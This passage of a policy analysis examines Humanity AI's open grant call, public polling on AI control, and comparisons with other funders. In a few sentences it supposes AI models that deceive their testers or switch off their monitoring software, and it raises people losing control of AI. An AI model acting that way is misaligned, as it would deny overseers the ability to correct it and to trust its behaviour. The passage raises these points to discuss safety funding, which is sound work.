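The call could therefore fund from 10 grants, if all were the maximum size, to 133, if all were the minimum. Humanity AI did not divide the money among the tiers in advance and said the mix would depend on the applications. If each tier received a third of the money and its grants averaged the midpoint of its range, there would be about 44 grants.

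A grant can last up to three years. Spread over that period, the smallest grant would provide $25,000 a year, which doesn't cover one full-time employee in most of the country, so the smallest grants will probably go to short projects. Humanity AI plans to pay grants upfront where feasible, which should help new groups that lack the reserves to wait for reimbursement.

### Four invented proposals

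The following proposals are invented, to show how the rules would probably apply.

A group of teachers asks for $140,000 to hold an assembly on AI rules for their schools. The request closely matches one of Humanity AI's own examples, and it fits the education priority and the first approach. The teachers would need a charity as lead applicant. A plan for getting the school board to adopt the rules would strengthen their case.

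If a community college asked for $90,000 to teach adults how to use chatbots, Humanity AI would almost certainly reject the request as AI literacy. The exclusion covers only projects that are *primarily* about skills, so the college could include some teaching in a larger project in which students negotiate rules for the college's use of AI.

An economic research institute wants $400,000 to measure how many call-center jobs companies have cut because of AI. The subject fits the labor area, but the proposal is only for research. It might qualify if call-center workers chose the questions, helped collect the data and used the results to campaign for limits on automation. Adding a few workers to an advisory board would probably not be enough, since the institute would still set the agenda.

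Finally, a warehouse workers' union asks for $600,000 to build a tool that checks whether scheduling software treats its members fairly. It runs on an open-weight model, and members help design it. The project fits labor and the second approach, whose listed examples include audits, and it would receive priority because its model is open-weight. If Humanity AI classed the tool as a product, the union would also have to show that it was novel and filled a gap. The most likely obstacle is the union's tax status, but partnering with a charity could solve that.

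### Results so far

By early December 2026, about six weeks after the deadline, Humanity AI did not appear to have announced any awards or the number of applicants. It is therefore too early to tell whether the call reached people new to the subject or whether most applications came from organisations with experienced grant writers.

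## What agenda do the areas share, and where does AI safety fit?

All five areas share the argument that people choose how AI develops, that a few companies now make most of those choices, and that the people affected should have a say. Few of them can pay for lawyers, researchers or organisers, so philanthropy should. AI safety starts from a different worry, that very capable systems could cause a disaster through misuse or by acting against human intentions. Humanity AI's funders have said almost nothing about that risk.

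At the launch, Jawando said, "AI is not destiny, it is design." When it announced its aligned grants, the MacArthur Foundation wrote that the public and policymakers should understand that Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable. People clearly have a choice in a single decision, such as whether a school buys a tutoring program. They have less choice over the industry's general direction, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. A law that binds every company could solve that problem, so it makes sense for the funders to support groups that work on policy.

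Palfrey objected to leaving the decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* gives an economic reason for the same objection. Companies in a free market concentrate on a narrow set of profitable uses, while work such as detecting illegal mines gets less money than its value to society justifies. But schools, hospitals and employers decide which AI systems to use and how, so residents can win a local dispute without persuading an AI company.

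Katy Knight, president of Siegel Endowment, called AI's future "a democratic challenge" rather than a technical problem for engineers in the endowment's announcement of the first pooled grants. She is right about questions of value, such as whether a college should let software screen its applicants. But if a model deceives the people testing it, engineers have to find out why, whoever is in charge. Much AI safety research deals with technical problems like this.

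Palfrey called it essential for philanthropy to fund organisations that help shape AI governance and inform public thinking. If AI companies funded these organisations instead, the money could compromise their independence. But foundations are also unelected, and when they pick the groups that speak for the public, a few wealthy institutions still decide whom policymakers hear. The open call reduces this problem by letting communities set their own goals, although the funders chose the subjects and wrote the rules.

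At the launch, Siegel published three funding priorities based on this argument: a wider group of decision-makers, stronger organisations for bringing people together, and shared public goods. In its copy of the May 2026 grants announcement, Omidyar Network listed "talent, evidence, public voice, and public goods". Adding evidence fits the first grantees, many of which do research.

Mozilla already supports this kind of public good. Its subsidiary Mozilla Data Collective helps communities share language and cultural data on their own terms, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). The alternative is for companies to take such data from the web without clear consent.

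### Does the public want more control?

In May 2026 the funders cited polling by the Pew Research Center, which found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and that 55 percent wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. Pew's *AI in Americans' lives* also reported that a majority felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

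Newer polls show that the worry has lasted:

- **Concern.** The share of adults who are more concerned than excited was 52 percent in the survey covered by TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that concern was rising among young adults, who fear for jobs.
- **Speed.** Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February. They found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In October, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the first figure at 64 percent.
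- **Trust.** In the February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

These results support the case for public control only indirectly, because people can distrust companies and still not want to take part in governing AI. People also mean different things by control. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. Americans were more open to AI in medicine if a person reviewed its work. A patient who wants a doctor to make the final decision is asking for professional judgment, which a community assembly can't provide.

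Businesses want control too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of business owners and executives thought full ownership and control of their AI systems should be a priority. Workers may have less control over AI if their employers get this.

The two Pew figures don't show that people reject "the current power dynamics" rather than AI as a whole, though Siegel Endowment read them as proof of this. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may be just as worried if a local committee makes the decision. People who think AI is moving too fast may want a general slowdown, which is not one of Humanity AI's stated aims.

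People may also want control for themselves without wanting to share it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 50 percent of adults were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, and only 15 percent were.

None of these findings concerns philanthropy or particular grants, so they can't show that the public would choose to fund Partnership on AI or meetings in libraries. The low trust in government is also awkward for Humanity AI, because many of its grantees work through legislators and regulators. The grantees could answer that poor regulation is a reason to improve it.

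People who want the public to have a say also disagree about method. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues for a global consultation through AI platforms, on the grounds that no other format is fast enough. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, far more people than AI Civics could bring into libraries. But such a consultation would depend on the companies whose power it was meant to check, and it wouldn't help residents who want to stop their town from signing a particular contract.

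### What does "security" cover?

Humanity AI's funders use "security" to mean product safety, fair automated decisions, national security, and the accountability of those who build and use AI. Accountability matters in the other three as well, and it is the only one of these meanings that MacArthur kept in the shorter list of areas it published with its aligned grants.

A broad duty of accountability could include AI safety. If a company released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, it would surely fall short of the "highest standards" the founders want. But in their main public statements, the funders do not mention the two subjects that most clearly set AI safety apart. One is alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The other is loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

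Two of their remarks come close. Jawando said at the launch that people must steer technology, "not the other way around", but she was talking about who benefits from AI and whose values shape it. Lori McGlinchey, who directs the Ford Foundation's technology program, used the foundation's announcement of the pooled grants to praise people who work "to align technology with our democratic values".

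McGlinchey's "align" is mainly about which values should guide AI. Alignment researchers also ask how to make a system follow any chosen values, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A society could agree on its values and still fail to build a system that follows them, and engineers could build a perfectly obedient system for an owner who uses it to harm people.

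No grant announced so far is specifically for alignment research. The closest work is probably Partnership on AI's early assessment of AI agents.

### Where do the two concerns meet?

Public-interest groups and AI safety researchers can use many of the same tools.

**Standards** can require a company to test a system before release and publish the results. A single law could require tests for both bias in hiring software and a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

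Outside auditors need access to a company's AI system and records, and companies have reasons to refuse. If a civil rights group wins a legal right of access for auditors, safety researchers may be able to use it too.

**Evaluations** are tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. The open call can fund them, but their requirements vary widely. Testing speech recognition on children who stammer requires recordings and the parents' consent. Researchers need security expertise and a safe place to run the experiment if they want to test whether an AI agent would switch off its monitoring software.

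Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. This suits car crashes and wrongful loan refusals, where a court can identify the victim and put a price on the damage. It works less well for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so rules that apply before release matter more for the worst risks.

Some groups from both sides already campaign together. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US union federation. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign on extreme risks from AI, also support it. Ekō's petition page, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), lists the declaration's five principles, which include keeping humans in charge, preventing the concentration of power and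 holding AI companies accountable.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Groups can agree on principles this broad more easily than on a budget. For example, a teachers' union and Pause AI can both support keeping humans in charge, but they would probably spend $1 million very differently.

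### How do other funders' calls compare?

Two large funding calls by other funders in 2026 show Humanity AI's place among funders. The Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, asked for proposals on how "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, can help make advanced AI safe. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, ran the second round of its People-First AI Fund for local charities.

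| | Humanity AI | Astralis Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Give US communities power over AI | Help middle powers make advanced AI safer | Help US non-profits explore AI for their own work |
| Total | $10 million | About $10 million | $50 million |
| Size of grant | $75,000 to $1 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | About $307,000 on average |
| Eligible work | Community-led projects in education, labor and culture | Research, writing, building and convening | Community services, arts and culture, local journalism |
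| Stage | Closed 21 October | Closed 23 October | 163 grantees announced 1 October |

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* starts from the forecast that developers will probably build AI capable of automating AI research within a decade, and that each generation of systems could then build the next one faster. The dangers it lists include biological and cyber weapons, a small group gaining power that nobody else can check, and AI systems that permanently disempower or kill humanity.

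Astralis shares Humanity AI's fear of concentrated power but wants to spread influence among countries. A proposal to make Britain a neutral evaluator of American and Chinese models would suit Astralis's funding call well but be ineligible for Humanity AI's, which is for work with US communities.

The OpenAI Foundation's call sounds more like Humanity AI's, since both funders want communities to shape AI. They differ mostly on AI adoption, which Humanity AI's call excludes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) features one grantee, the Rural Opportunity Institute, that used AI for back-office work and helped partner schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services. Another, JustFix, is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. A charity that only wanted to use AI in its office would probably have to apply to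 the OpenAI Foundation.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's products or none. But applicants had to show a real interest in exploring AI, according to the foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026). A group that wanted to keep AI out of its workplace would have a better chance with Humanity AI. The OpenAI Foundation also excluded programs in larger institutions, including think tanks and university research centers, which rules out applicants like the Brookings initiative that MacArthur funds.

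None of the three calls is mainly for technical safety research. The OpenAI Foundation has a separate program for that work, AI Resilience, which supports "practical technical solutions" for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. AI Resilience is a standing program, not an open call, so it isn't directly comparable with the three calls in the table.

### Objections and replies

Published criticism of Humanity AI is scarce. The four objections below are the author's own, although other writers' arguments support some of them.

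**The areas are too broad to guide choices.** Almost any project on AI and society fits at least one area, and the shared argument doesn't help much in choosing among projects. A funder couldn't use it to decide whether $500,000 would do more for legal work on colleges or for journalism. Brookings' *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* recommends that people who invest in AI for public benefit coordinate around a few ambitious applications, because one breakthrough could prove the need for a different way of building AI.

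Humanity AI's funders reply that their grantees' work is "mutually reinforcing", with policy research strengthening accountability and journalists exposing what powerful companies do. A reporter's investigation could give TechEquity material for a campaign, but the projects in almost any set of grants could help each other in this way, so the objection seems right. The open call partly addresses it by limiting the areas and ruling out some kinds of work.

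**The sums are too small.** Humanity AI's commitment is small next to the industry's spending and not especially large for philanthropy. Pollard reported that the Gates Foundation had committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming around the world. The OpenAI Foundation's single $50 million round exceeds the $28 million that MacArthur and Humanity AI are known to have granted or set aside.

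The best reply is that changing a rule costs far less than building an AI system. A small legal team can win a case that binds a company worth billions. That argument doesn't apply to public goods such as shared computing power, where $10 million buys very little. If the funders want to provide those, they will need government money or much larger grants.

**Severe risks get too little attention.** If Astralis's forecast is right, Humanity AI's five years could include much of the time left to prepare for them. Gaining a say over school software would matter little if people then lost control of AI altogether.

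One defence of Humanity AI's priorities is that funders should specialise, and its members know more about workers and artists than about alignment. That argument depends on other funders covering the severe risks well. Public opinion is a weaker defence. The Foundation for American Innovation found that voters lean toward worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, but voters could be wrong about which danger is greater. Humanity AI could still contribute to AI safety at low cost by supporting audits, evaluations and access rules that also serve its own priorities.

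**Grants may not be able to make employers use AI to "enhance, not replace" workers.** An employer that can do the same work with fewer people has a strong reason to cut jobs, and a grant to a research institute doesn't change that. The public does seem to share the founders' concern, though concern alone won't save jobs. When Rainie and Anderson asked people to choose between two statements, 64 percent agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, while 36 percent thought it will free people from routine tasks to find greater purpose.

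Grants can pay for organising, legal advice and campaigns, which help workers bargain. Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on the use of AI in their 2023 contracts, but they had strong unions and went on strike for months. Most US workers have no union, and a say in how AI replaces them may be a more realistic goal than preventing it. They could seek advance notice, retraining and a share of the savings.
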